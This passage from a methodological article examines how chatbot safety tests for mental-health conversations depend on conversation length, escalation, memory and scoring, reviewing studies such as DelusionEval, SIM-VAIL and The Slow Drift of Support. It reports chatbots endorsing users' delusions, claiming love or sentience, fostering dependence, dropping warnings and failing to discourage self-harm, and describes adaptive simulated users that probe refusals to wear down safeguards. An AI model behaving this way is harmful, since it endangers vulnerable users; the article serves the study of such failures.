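Real conversations that end badly can be far longer. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 per person. These are extreme cases, and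 they don't show how long a typical harmful conversation is.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin and colleagues) accepts that short tests have practical advantages and describes five turns as a common standard among newer tests. That is long enough for a chatbot to start talking about its relationship with the user, and short enough for people to label the transcripts reliably. But harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, so a result from five turns may not apply to those longer conversations.

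Morrin and colleagues want researchers to calibrate short tests against long conversations. They suggest running occasional extended sessions, moving a short window along a longer conversation and scoring each position, or analysing complete real transcripts. They don't test these methods in the article. If the chatbot receives only the text inside the moving window, the tester can't see the effect of anything that came before.

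Cost is one reason tests are short. A model has to process the whole conversation again for every new reply. If each turn adds the same amount of text, a 100-turn conversation requires about 92 times as much processing as a 10-turn one. Providers can reduce the processing by storing text the model has already processed, but running every scenario for 100 turns would still be expensive. A tester could instead run every scenario for 10 turns and a random selection of them for 100.

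### More chances to fail, or a higher risk per turn

Longer conversations contain more failures even if the chatbot never gets worse, simply because they contain more replies. Suppose the risk of a failure is the same in every turn, and call it *h*. The chance of getting through one turn safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n turns is 1 − h multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure within n turns is therefore:

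1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

At a constant risk of 0.5% per turn, 4.9% of conversations contain a failure within 10 turns, 9.5% within 20 and 39% within 100. OpenAI warned that safeguards may degrade in long conversations, which would mean that the per-turn risk, h, rises as the conversation continues. An increase from 4.9% to 39% would not be evidence of this, because it occurs even when h is constant.

Comparisons between studies need to account for session length. Suppose one study finds failures in 8% of its 10-turn conversations, and another study of a different chatbot finds them in 15% of its 20-turn conversations. The two chatbots may be equally safe per turn, even though the second failure rate is almost twice the first, because a constant per-turn risk that produces an 8% failure rate over 10 turns produces 15.4% over 20.

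A short test also can't show what happens later in a conversation. Suppose Alder's risk is 0.5% in every turn. Birch's risk is also 0.5% for the first 20 turns, then rises to 2%. A third invented chatbot, Cedar, has a risk of 1% for the first ten turns and none after that, because by then it has always detected that the user is unwell.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a failure within 20 turns | Within 100 turns |
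|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9.5% | 39% |
| Birch | 9.5% | 82% |
| Cedar | 9.6% | 9.6% |

All three would score about the same on a 20-turn test, but a user who stays for 100 turns is more than eight times as likely to see a failure from Birch as from Cedar.

The formula also offers a simple way to do the calibration that Morrin and colleagues ask for. If 5% of 10-turn conversations contain a failure and the risk per turn is constant, about 40% of 100-turn conversations should contain one. An observed rate near 40% would suggest that the short test was a fair guide to the risk per turn. A rate of 70% would mean that the risk per turn rises later in the conversation, and 15% would mean that it falls.

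With enough conversations, a tester can estimate the risk at each turn directly by dividing the number of conversations that first fail in that turn by the number that reached it without failing. These estimates can fall even if the chatbot never improves. For example, if half the scenarios carry a 10% risk per turn and the other half carry none, the average risk in the first turn is 5%. After ten turns, about two thirds of the risky conversations have already failed, so most of the remaining conversations are safe ones, and the average risk in the next turn is only 2.6%. Falling estimates may therefore reflect which conversations are left. Rising estimates are stronger evidence that the risk within conversations has changed, because this kind of selection pushes the average down.

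These calculations cover only the first failure. Once a chatbot has given a harmful reply, that reply becomes part of the context and may make another harmful reply more likely, so the risk of a second failure needs a separate estimate.

### Conversations that end without a failure

Researchers who study how long patients live after treatment face a similar problem, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their methods, called *survival analysis*, also work for conversations. A *survival curve* shows the share of conversations that have not yet failed after each turn. The tester calculates it by multiplying the chances of getting safely through each turn so far. This method allows the risk to differ from turn to turn.

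In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied this to nine models. After a model answered a factual question correctly, they tried up to eight times to talk it out of its answer. A conversation failed at the first wrong answer. If the model kept answering correctly for all eight turns, they treated the conversation as *censored*, meaning they knew it had lasted at least eight turns but not whether it would have failed later.

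Real and simulated users also leave at different times, and a tester has to decide what to do with the conversations they leave unfinished. In this invented example, a test of 100 conversations lasts up to 30 turns:

| Turns | Conversations at the start | First failures | Users who leave without a failure | Chance of getting through safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 95% |
| 11–20 | 80 | 8 | 12 | 90% |
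| 21–30 | 60 | 9 | 0 | 85% |

Multiplying the three chances gives a 72.7% chance of no failure within 30 turns, so the estimated risk of a failure is 27.3%. Dividing the 22 failures by all 100 conversations would give 22%, which is too low because it treats users who left after ten turns as if they had safely completed 30. Leaving those users out would give 22 out of 73, or 30%, which is too high because it ignores their safe turns.

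This method is called the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*. The example uses blocks of ten turns and assumes that users leave at the end of a block, but testers normally calculate the estimate turn by turn. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses it for safety in ten-turn conversations, where a failure is the first reply whose safety score falls below a set threshold.

The method assumes that users who left would have faced the same risk as those who stayed. This is reasonable when a conversation stops at the turn limit, but less so when a user leaves because the chatbot has persuaded him to phone his sister. That conversation can no longer fail, yet the calculation treats him as if he might have stayed and the chatbot might have failed later. Statisticians call his departure a *competing event* and count it separately. The tester can then report how many conversations had failed by turn 30, how many had ended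 with the user seeking help and how many were still going.

The chatbot may also end the conversation. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, and Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last one. This could protect a user from further delusional talk, or it could leave them alone when they most need help. Morrin and colleagues note that psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends prematurely tend to do worse, and that sudden disconnections on crisis lines can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove chatbots cause harm by ending conversations. A tester should therefore decide before the test when such an ending counts as a failure.

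Survival methods can also measure how long a chatbot takes to do something right. In the 30 messages from Sterna and colleagues, a man gradually moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. By the 20th message, five of the 15 models had begun to describe his state in clinical terms. Six more did so between the 21st and 26th messages, and four never did. A test that stopped at the 20th message would not have separated those six from the four that never did. The later messages are also more openly psychotic, so the six slower models may have needed a clearer message more than a longer conversation.

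The ranking of models can also change with conversation length. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tracked how long models could keep following instructions in conversations of up to 50 turns. MiniMax-M2 started level with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but dropped sharply after ten turns and was no better than the second-tier models by turn 15. Even a well-matched comparison can therefore give a ranking that holds only at the length tested. However, these were not sensitive conversations, and a model that forgets instructions may still recognise a crisis.

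### Experiments that vary the length

The studies by Moore, Mock and colleagues and by Nicholls and colleagues place the same test messages after histories of different lengths. They score each reply separately, so a longer history doesn't automatically give the chatbot more chances to fail. But other things change along with the length, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

The main test in *DelusionEval* replays 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, from the conversations of 18 people. The tested model answers each user message in an excerpt, always with the original conversation as its history. A judge then scores each reply for the behaviour the excerpt was chosen to study, such as endorsing a delusion.

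To study the effect of session length, the researchers tested one model, GPT-5.4, by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. In excerpts with suicidal users, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 added messages. Those messages amount to about 175 turns, far more than most tests include.

The effect differed between behaviours. With each additional 100 messages, behaviour such as expressing love for the user rose by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4, while discouraging harm fell by about 4. Flattery and active help with harm showed no clear change. Testers who looked only for harmful help would probably have concluded that session length made no difference.

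The added messages come from conversations that went badly, mostly with GPT-4o, so the longer history also contains more delusional talk from the user and more bad replies from the original chatbot. GPT-5.4 may have copied those replies. To check this, Moore and colleagues adjusted statistically for how many of the earlier replies already showed the behaviour in question, and the effects of length remained. But the adjustment doesn't account for other differences in the history, such as how ill the user seemed. A cleaner experiment would be to add 350 messages about cooking and work to the same excerpt and see whether the replies still got worse.

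The set of excerpts also changes. The researchers included excerpts from near the beginning of a conversation in the starting figure but dropped them from the 350-message figure, because fewer than 350 messages came before them. Part of the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% could therefore come from comparing different excerpts. The researchers repeated the analysis with a constant set of excerpts for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but don't report doing so for self-harm.

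There are also only 40 excerpts on discouraging self-harm, from six people, so one or two people could account for much of the change. The judge scored the replies to every user message in those excerpts, including messages that may not have called for any mention of self-harm, so the 30.0% is hard to interpret as a rate of dangerous replies. The increase is more informative, although its size is uncertain.

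Nicholls and colleagues used a single long conversation with GPT-5 from September 2025. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers then gave five other models one of 12 test messages with no history, after the first 50 turns, or after all 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens). They seem to count each message as a turn, so 116 turns would be 58 exchanges. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for four kinds of risky behaviour and four kinds of safe behaviour.

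With longer conversation histories, some models scored worse and others scored better. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08 over the full range. But GPT-5.2's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 over the first 50 turns, and its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 after the full conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was already 1.65 with no history and didn't change significantly.

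A longer delusional conversation can make a model safer by giving it more evidence that the user is ill. In one test message, Lee proposed experiments to test whether reality is a simulation. With no history, GPT-5.2 rejected the idea of a simulation but offered some tests of perception. After 50 turns, it refused to help design experiments and pointed out that Lee's interpretations were becoming fixed. On its own, the message could have come from someone interested in philosophy, but the history made it clear that Lee was ill. GPT-4o adopted Lee's beliefs despite having the same evidence.

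The gap in risk between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 was 0.44 points with no conversation history and 1.46 points after 50 turns, so a single-message test would have understated it.

As in *DelusionEval*, the longer history also contains more escalation. In the first 50 turns, Lee and the chatbot mainly speculate about the simulation. By the end, the chatbot has taken a name, has claimed to be conscious and has become the centre of Lee's life. We can't tell how much of the change between 50 and 116 turns comes from the extra text and how much from this escalation. The test used only one user and one conversation, and nearly every combination of model, history and message got a single reply. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history came before it, which could have influenced their scores.

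With a longer history, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 became safer in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, while GPT-5.4 became less safe in *DelusionEval*. Both results may reflect one pattern, in which safety first improves and then declines as a conversation gets longer. Nicholls and colleagues started from no history, and nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came in the first 50 turns. The *DelusionEval* excerpts already include up to 20 messages, which may be enough for the model to recognise that something is wrong. Further messages would then add little new information but more pressure to go along with the user. Testing this explanation would require one model, one set of test messages and many more than three conversation lengths.

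OpenAI has compared two versions of GPT-5 in long conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models had maintained "over 95% reliability" in such conversations. The test users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI based the conversations on real situations and selected them because they were likely to cause failures. Morrin and colleagues describe the test as lasting 40 turns and report that the August 2025 version gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more stable.

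This supports OpenAI's earlier warning, at least for the August version. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 says that the company's prepared tests typically use very long conversations in which earlier models have already behaved badly. If this test did the same, a longer history could also contain more bad examples to copy. On the test for delusions, psychosis and mania, the August version scored 27% and the October version 93%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built its mental health tests around cases its existing models handled poorly. This may exaggerate the improvement, because an older model will tend to score badly on a test built from its own failures.

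The meaning of "95% reliability" also depends on whether it refers to replies or whole conversations. If 5% of replies are failures and each is independent of the others, 87% of 40-turn conversations contain at least one failure, compared with 5% if the figure refers to conversations. The 87% would probably be lower in practice because failures tend to cluster in the same difficult conversations, but the gap is large enough that the percentage means little without its unit. OpenAI's text gives neither the unit nor the number of conversations.

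In May 2026, OpenAI reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in conversations about harming others. Both figures compare the system before and after the update in conversations where an early message changes the meaning of a later request. Neither compares long conversations with short ones, so the improvement could be just as large in short conversations, in which case length would matter as much as before.

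Researchers can also look for an effect of length in ordinary chat logs, but there the chatbot's behaviour may have affected how long the conversation lasted. Moore, Anthis and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. They think safeguards may have weakened as the conversations went on, or users may have kept talking because the chatbot said it loved them. A test that fixes the length in advance can at least rule out the second explanation.

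### Many sessions and memory

Many people talk to a chatbot over hundreds of sessions. If the chatbot has memory, the model usually receives a short summary or a list of facts from earlier sessions, which may leave out the user's exact words or how serious they sounded.

In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), Min, Chandra and colleagues simulated 60 sessions for each user. They based the users on chat histories donated by 22 people who had each used a chatbot for at least six months. By varying the users' tone and knowledge of health, they turned the 22 histories into 1,584 personas. A small language model, Qwen 3-8B, played the users, and a larger one, Gemma 4-31B, played the assistant. After each session, the assistant could save or delete facts about the user. In later sessions, it received the saved facts and summaries of recent sessions, up to 6,144 tokens in total.

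In two versions of the simulation, after 30 sessions the user went through a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The user never mentioned it again in one version and came back to it one to three times in the other. A third version had no crisis. Running every persona through these combinations gave 14,256 simulations.

The judges assessed whether advice was well timed. Long-term plans are premature for someone who is still in danger, while advice on calming down comes too late for someone who is ready to arrange therapy. Min and colleagues compared the conversations around a crisis with calm stretches of the same simulations, matched for topic and the user's state of recovery. Premature advice made up 7.4% of all advice after a crisis and 2.3% in the calm stretches. When the user was ready for longer-term help, the advice still suited an earlier stage of recovery in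 19.2% of cases after a crisis and 14.4% in the calm stretches.

Missing support was much more common than bad advice. Only 1.8% of sessions contained something clearly unhelpful. When the user didn't return to the crisis, support that clinicians expected was missing from 59% of sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. Most often the assistant failed to follow up or plan the next steps. When the user brought the crisis up again, these rates fell to 31%, 38% and 67%. The assistant seems to have relied partly on the user to raise the subject, even though it had a memory. The researchers acknowledge that some users may not want a chatbot to remind them of a crisis, so some of these omissions may be harmless or even welcome.

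The study can't show whether 30 earlier sessions made the assistant better or worse at handling a crisis, because the crisis always came at the same point. To find out, the researchers could place the same crisis in the first, tenth and thirtieth sessions, or delete the assistant's memory just before it. Comparing the crisis with the calm stretches doesn't help, since those come from equally long histories. All 14,256 simulations also derive from only 22 people and test one assistant. The researchers built its memory system, and commercial chatbots may remember different things.

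OpenAI tested its safety summaries, the notes that carry warning signs into later sessions, on GPT-5.5 Instant. Safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI rated the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note about suicidal thoughts could make the chatbot overcautious in later sessions.

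In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50% of its replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Much of this gap probably comes from choosing excerpts where the original replies were harmful, since new replies to the same messages will tend to be less extreme. Part of it may also come from the test's lack of a memory system, because the original chatbots may have had memories and instructions that the test left out.

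A tester can measure the effect of memory by splitting one scenario into two sessions and running it with memory on and off. The first session contains the warning sign, and the second contains the risky request. With memory off, even a perfect model may grant the request, because nothing in the second session shows that the user is at risk.

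## How risk builds over the turns of a conversation

*Escalation* is the rise in danger or pressure from one turn to the next. A tester can choose it separately from length, since a conversation can run for a hundred turns about cooking without becoming more dangerous, or go from small talk to a suicidal crisis in four. In the experiments on length, both often changed at once, as in Lee's increasingly delusional conversation.

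A conversation can escalate in several ways. The situation can become more severe, as when low mood turns into a wish to die, or the user can become more explicit about a danger that was there from the start. The user can also press harder for a particular answer, grow more attached to the chatbot, or deny a risk they admitted earlier. A test that changes all of these together can't show which one the chatbot failed to handle.

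### One conversation, scored turn by turn

In this invented conversation, a woman may be entering a manic episode. Alder and Birch receive the same six messages, and a judge scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 3 (clearly harmful). A score of 2 or 3 counts as a failure.

| Turn | The user | Alder | Score | Birch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for help naming a business | Suggests names | 0 | Suggests names | 0 |
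| 2 | Mentions that she has barely slept for four nights and feels wonderful | Admires her energy | 1 | Asks about the lack of sleep | 0 |
| 3 | Writes that only the chatbot understands her | Agrees that they have a special bond | 2 | Encourages her to talk to a friend | 0 |
| 4 | Plans to invest all her savings tomorrow | Praises her courage | 3 | Urges her to wait and see a doctor | 0 |
| 5 | Insists that the lack of sleep is nothing | Questions this and suggests waiting | 1 | Agrees that it is nothing | 2 |
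| 6 | Asks for a plan for tomorrow | Declines and urges her to see a doctor | 0 | Writes the plan | 3 |

Alder looks safer if the tester scores only the last reply (0 against Birch's 3), Birch looks safer if the tester averages all six replies (0.83 against Alder's 1.17), and they tie if only the worst reply counts. A developer couldn't tell from any of these figures that Alder missed an early warning sign and later recovered, while Birch did well until the user played the problem down. The two chatbots therefore need different fixes. Alder's recovery may come too late, because a real user could have moved her savings right after turn 4.

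Ending each conversation at the first failure would hide even more. Alder's conversation would end at turn 3, before its worst reply and its recovery, and Birch's would end at turn 5, before it wrote the plan.

### Scripted and adaptive escalation

The escalation in this example is *scripted*, meaning the tester decides every step in advance. In *adaptive* escalation, the user's next step depends on the chatbot's last reply.

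*The Psychogenic Machine* uses scripts of 12 messages, in four phases of three. The user starts with general remarks about loneliness or curiosity, begins to see hidden patterns, becomes convinced of them and plans to act on them. Each of the eight stories comes in two versions with the same first phase. The user states the delusion and the harmful intention openly in the explicit version, but only hints at them in the implicit version and makes the harmful request sound innocent.

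Because both versions tell the same story, comparing them shows the effect of explicitness. Across eight models, the chatbots suggested professional or social help in an average of 2.89 of the last six turns in the explicit version, but only 1.55 in the implicit one. They also endorsed the delusions more in the implicit version, averaging 1.07 rather than 0.76 on a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (agrees with it or builds on it). Part of the gap may be unavoidable, since even a very good chatbot has less information when the user only hints at the delusion. But in 51 of all 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested help in the last six turns, by which time the user had been describing the delusion for a while.

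Scoring each turn also showed when the models reacted. Claude Sonnet 4, the best performer, began suggesting help early and kept doing so. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst, rarely suggested it even in the last turn.

The most dangerous messages always come last in these scripts, so the scripts can't be used to separate the effects of severity and position in the conversation. Also sending those messages in a new chat would show how much the earlier turns matter. One script also ends with the user thanking the chatbot for information that a careful chatbot would have refused to give.

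Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, compared scripted and adaptive pressure. They had GPT-5.2 write profiles of 50 imaginary patients. Each profile included a life history, a psychological weak point, a plan for raising the pressure over 20 turns and a description of the replies that would count as a breach. GPT-5.2 then played the patients in conversations with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. With scripted pressure, the patient followed the plan whatever the chatbot replied. With adaptive pressure, GPT-5.2 checked each reply for signs that the chatbot was giving way and chose its next move accordingly. Either way, the conversation ended at the first breach or after 20 turns.

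One of the patients is a man who has recently stopped drinking and distrusts the health system. In the scripted version, he starts with everyday matters, gradually comes to treat the chatbot's practical advice as a professional relationship, and finally asks it to take his side against the authorities. The adaptive version keeps his background but has him adjust his requests to how the chatbot refuses them. Gemini eventually agreed to support him every night as a confidential sponsor.

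The chatbots failed about equally often under both kinds of pressure, in 131 of 150 scripted conversations and 132 of 150 adaptive ones. But they failed much sooner under adaptive pressure. According to the revised paper, *Large Language Models in Multi-Turn Mental Health Dialogues*, the first breach came after an average of 4.64 turns with adaptive pressure and 8.21 with scripted pressure. (The earlier version gave 9.21 for the scripted conversations.)

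A tester who recorded only whether each chatbot failed within 20 turns would have concluded that adapting the pressure made no difference. Nearly nine in ten conversations failed anyway, so adaptive pressure could raise the total only slightly. With a limit of five turns, the difference would probably have been large.

The average time to a breach can also mislead, because it leaves out conversations with no breach. Under scripted pressure, Grok 3's breaches came earliest on average, but 22% of its conversations had none, a higher share than for either of the other two chatbots. The survival methods described earlier account for both the timing of breaches and the conversations without one.

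Many of the breaches were also fairly mild, so a breach rate of nearly 90% should not be read as a rate of serious danger. A promise that everything will definitely be fine counts as a breach, just as encouraging self-harm does. Of the breaches that Cheng and colleagues could classify, excessive reassurance and encouraging dependence together made up 69.5% under scripted pressure and 62.1% under adaptive pressure. Reassurance can still do harm, for example by feeding compulsive checking in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

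Scripts make chatbots easier to compare, but adaptive pressure is better for finding out how quickly a persistent user could get past the safeguards. Cheng and colleagues argue that adaptive pressure also resembles how people in acute distress behave, as they may seize on any reassuring phrase and ask for more. This is plausible, but their simulated patient also plans how to exploit each weakness, which most people in a crisis presumably don't.

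### Thirty kinds of user and nine chatbots

Weilnhammer and colleagues also used adaptive pressure. Their test, SIM-VAIL, varies both who the user is and what the user wants from the conversation.

The user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The user also has one of six aims:

- to have a distorted belief confirmed
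- to get approval or help for a risky action
- to get reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- to depend on the chatbot emotionally
- to play down symptoms
- to present suffering or an extreme mental state as admirable

Combining them gives 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user with each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns. Claude's instructions ruled out direct requests for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot couldn't do well just by refusing obviously dangerous requests. A judge then scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10, for the whole conversation and for each turn.

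Users with psychosis or mania received the most concerning replies and users with OCD the least. Among the users' aims, glorifying extreme states, seeking dependence and seeking help with risky actions led to the highest scores, while seeking reassurance led to the lowest. Replies to users with OCD were generally fairly safe, but they were less safe when those users sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky action. A test that paired OCD only with reassurance-seeking would have missed this.

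Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, Weilnhammer and colleagues retested it with GPT-5 as both the user and the judge, and its score rose to 1.9. They still consider it the safest, but they didn't retest the other chatbots this way, so its 1.9 isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 3.02.

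To check whether the aims alone caused the problem, they also simulated a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims, in 18 conversations per chatbot. The scores were significantly lower, so the chatbots probably don't respond this badly to everyone. But part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the same praise for a bold plan may be harmless to a healthy user and dangerous to a manic one.

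Risk scores rose as the conversations went on. The rise was steepest for mania and psychosis, and it came earlier when users sought dependence or glorified their condition. The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so earlier mistakes didn't count toward later scores. But the simulated user could also push harder in later turns, so the rise doesn't show that the chatbots' safeguards weakened as conversations got longer.

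Weilnhammer and colleagues then used a statistical method called *clustering* to group conversations with similar patterns of scores. They found four types:

- **Low risk:** the score hardly rises.
- **Gradual escalation:** the score climbs over several turns.
- **Early escalation:** the score jumps after the first turn and stays high.
- **Recovery:** the score rises and then falls.

These types are useful as descriptions, but the boundaries between them are blurry. The researchers chose four groups using a measure of how much closer each conversation is to its own group than to the nearest other group. The measure can reach 1 for perfectly separate groups, but it was only 0.323 for four groups and 0.305 for three.

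### How stopping early affects the averages

Half of the SIM-VAIL conversations lasted eight turns or fewer. The simulated user could stop when it judged that the chatbot had failed or that the conversation was complete. To compare conversations of different lengths, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated each shorter conversation's last score up to turn 10. This method can make risk appear to rise even if the chatbot behaves the same way throughout.

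Suppose that every reply has a 20% chance of scoring 8 and otherwise scores 2, and that the test stops at the first 8. The average score then depends on how the tester treats the conversations that have ended:

| Turn | Average of conversations still running | Average with last scores repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 7.4 |

The average in the last column more than doubles because each failed conversation keeps counting as an 8 in every remaining turn. The individual conversations also look like escalation, since each failure appears as a row of 2s followed by an 8. No conversation can recover from a failure, because the test ends at the first one.

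Leaving out the finished conversations works in this example only because every conversation carries the same risk. When the risks differ, the selection effect described earlier lowers the average risk.

In the study's published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer raised the problem of repeated scores and asked whether chatbots might have calmed the conversations down if the test had continued. In response, Weilnhammer and colleagues continued 766 of the conversations to turn 10. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of them stayed in the same one of the four types. If the high scores had been chance fluctuations, as in the example above, most of the added scores would have dropped back to a low level and many more conversations would have changed type. So early stopping probably doesn't explain most of the pattern.

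The rise may still be smaller than it appears. The statistical test for rising scores has 7,289 *degrees of freedom*, a number normally smaller than the number of scores analysed. The original conversations had only 6,329 turns, so the test seems to have included filled-in turns.

If 766 conversations stopped early, at most 44 ran for the full ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in 90 conversations, so at least 46 of those stopped early, even though its average score was almost the lowest possible. The simulated user must often have stopped for some reason other than a failure, perhaps because it had given up. Testers should record why each conversation ended, since a chatbot whose user gives up after three turns has faced an easier test than one whose user continues for ten.

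### Changing a single message

Weilnhammer and colleagues think the rising scores come from a loop. The chatbot does something normally supportive, such as reassuring the user, but this strengthens the user's problem, and the user then seeks more of the same support. The same reviewer pointed out that rising scores alone don't demonstrate a loop, because a chatbot might get worse in a crisis whatever either side wrote. The reviewer suggested changing individual messages to see what happened next.

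The published study includes two such experiments. The researchers took about 500 conversations with at least one reply that had scored 7 or more, and found the first such reply in each. They excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two suitable conversations.

In the first experiment, researchers replaced the user's message just before the bad reply with a calmer one and had the chatbot answer again. They also had it answer the original message again, because a second attempt at a reply chosen for being bad will tend to be better even if the user's message stays the same. The chatbots responded much more safely to the calmer messages than to the original ones, so they were reacting to what the user had just written.

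In the second experiment, the researchers continued the conversation from both the chatbot's bad reply and a safer replacement. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored an average of 0.41 points lower after the safer reply, and the benefit showed no clear sign of fading.

This is good evidence that one bad reply makes the following ones worse, but 0.41 points is a small improvement on a scale from 1 to 10. Software that caught and rewrote only the first bad reply would probably leave much of the risk, at least with a user who keeps trying to make the chatbot fail. A real user might calm down more after a safer reply, but the experiment can't show this.

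### Separating delusion from distress

People with delusions are often distressed as well, so when a chatbot responds badly to them, the delusion or the distress could be the reason. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, separated the two by giving 30 simulated users two versions of the same 16-turn conversation. In both, the user starts without distress, becomes mildly and then moderately distressed, and finally has thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The opening turns are identical, but one version then adds a delusion, for example that the chatbot is sentient or that the user has a spiritual mission.

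The delusion made some of the six models much less likely to suggest help. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B suggested help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B suggested help more often when the user was delusional. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 67% of conversations as soon as the user showed mild distress.

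Comparison with the distress-only version shows that OLMo-3-7B can often deal with people in crisis, but that the delusion makes it less likely to do so. Without that version, a tester might have concluded that the model can't deal with people in crisis. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated user reacts to each reply, so the two conversations can come to differ in other ways too.

The weaker models could recognise distress when told to assess it, though they may not have done so otherwise. When Aquilina and colleagues instructed the models to assess the user's distress before replying, every model rated it as moderate in at least 88% of the last four turns, whether or not the user had a delusion. Assessing distress first made four weaker models less likely to enable harm when the user had no delusion, but this benefit largely disappeared when the user had one.

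Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the problem builds up as the chatbot accepts one delusional premise after another, making it harder to object later. Longer runs of such acceptance correlated with fewer suggestions of help in conversations with a delusion (−0.44) and slightly more in conversations without one (0.26). These correlations fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a model that readily agrees with users may also be less inclined to suggest help. The second SIM-VAIL experiment is a better test of this kind of claim because it changes one reply and measures the effect on later ones.

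The researchers also varied the pace of escalation. One schedule gave each of the four phases four turns, another spent eight turns on moderate distress, and a third spent eight on mild distress. The pace made almost no difference to the average results. But all three schedules placed the thoughts of self-harm or violence in the last four turns, starting at turn 13. A crisis at turn 2 might lead to different replies.

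### Withdrawing as warning signs accumulate

A chatbot can also engage less with the user as risk rises. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in OLMo-2-32b, an open model.

The researchers took seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour from earlier research, including hopelessness, a stressful life event and a previous suicide attempt. They created five fictional clients who each mention all seven, one per turn, in a different random order. Forty-three therapists and trainees played these clients, putting each statement into their own words. After each reply from the model, they recorded whether it had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific source of help and invited the client to continue talking.

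Nearly all of the 829 replies showed empathy, but only 14% invited the client to continue. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm without suicidal intent, Judd and colleagues estimate that the chance of an invitation was 0.8% in the seventh turn, about a sixth of the chance in the first. The model also became more likely to name the risk, and the odds of this rose by 62% roughly every two turns. A total score that added the criteria for inviting the client to continue and naming the risk could have stayed the same while both changed.

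Judd and colleagues argue that people who turn to a chatbot because they fear being judged may feel rejected when it withdraws. The transcripts can't show whether that happens, and a sympathetic reply may feel welcoming even without an explicit invitation. But many tests wouldn't detect the withdrawal. For example, the breaches that Cheng and colleagues looked for all involve the chatbot promising, endorsing or taking on too much, so a chatbot that politely backed away would pass.

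Random ordering avoids one weakness of the scripts in *The Psychogenic Machine*, because the most serious disclosure doesn't always come last. However, every turn in this study adds both a message and a risk factor, so we can't tell which made invitations rarer. A comparison with clients who mention one risk factor and then talk about ordinary things for six turns would help separate the two effects. The study also used only five of the 5,040 possible orders and tested only one model.

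### Dropping a correct warning

A user can become calmer while still being at risk. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested how three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya respond when a user plays down an emergency that the chatbot has already recognised. Most of the scenarios were about physical illness, but a user who takes back a remark about suicide presents a similar problem.

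In one conversation, a simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant told the Kenyan chatbot that her baby was moving less. The chatbot correctly treated this as an emergency. But when she wrote that she had felt a few small movements and that babies sleep a lot, it agreed that this could be normal. Other simulated users wrote that their symptom was minor or had stopped, that they were in no pain, that they didn't want to waste the hospital's time, or that they had read online that it was common.

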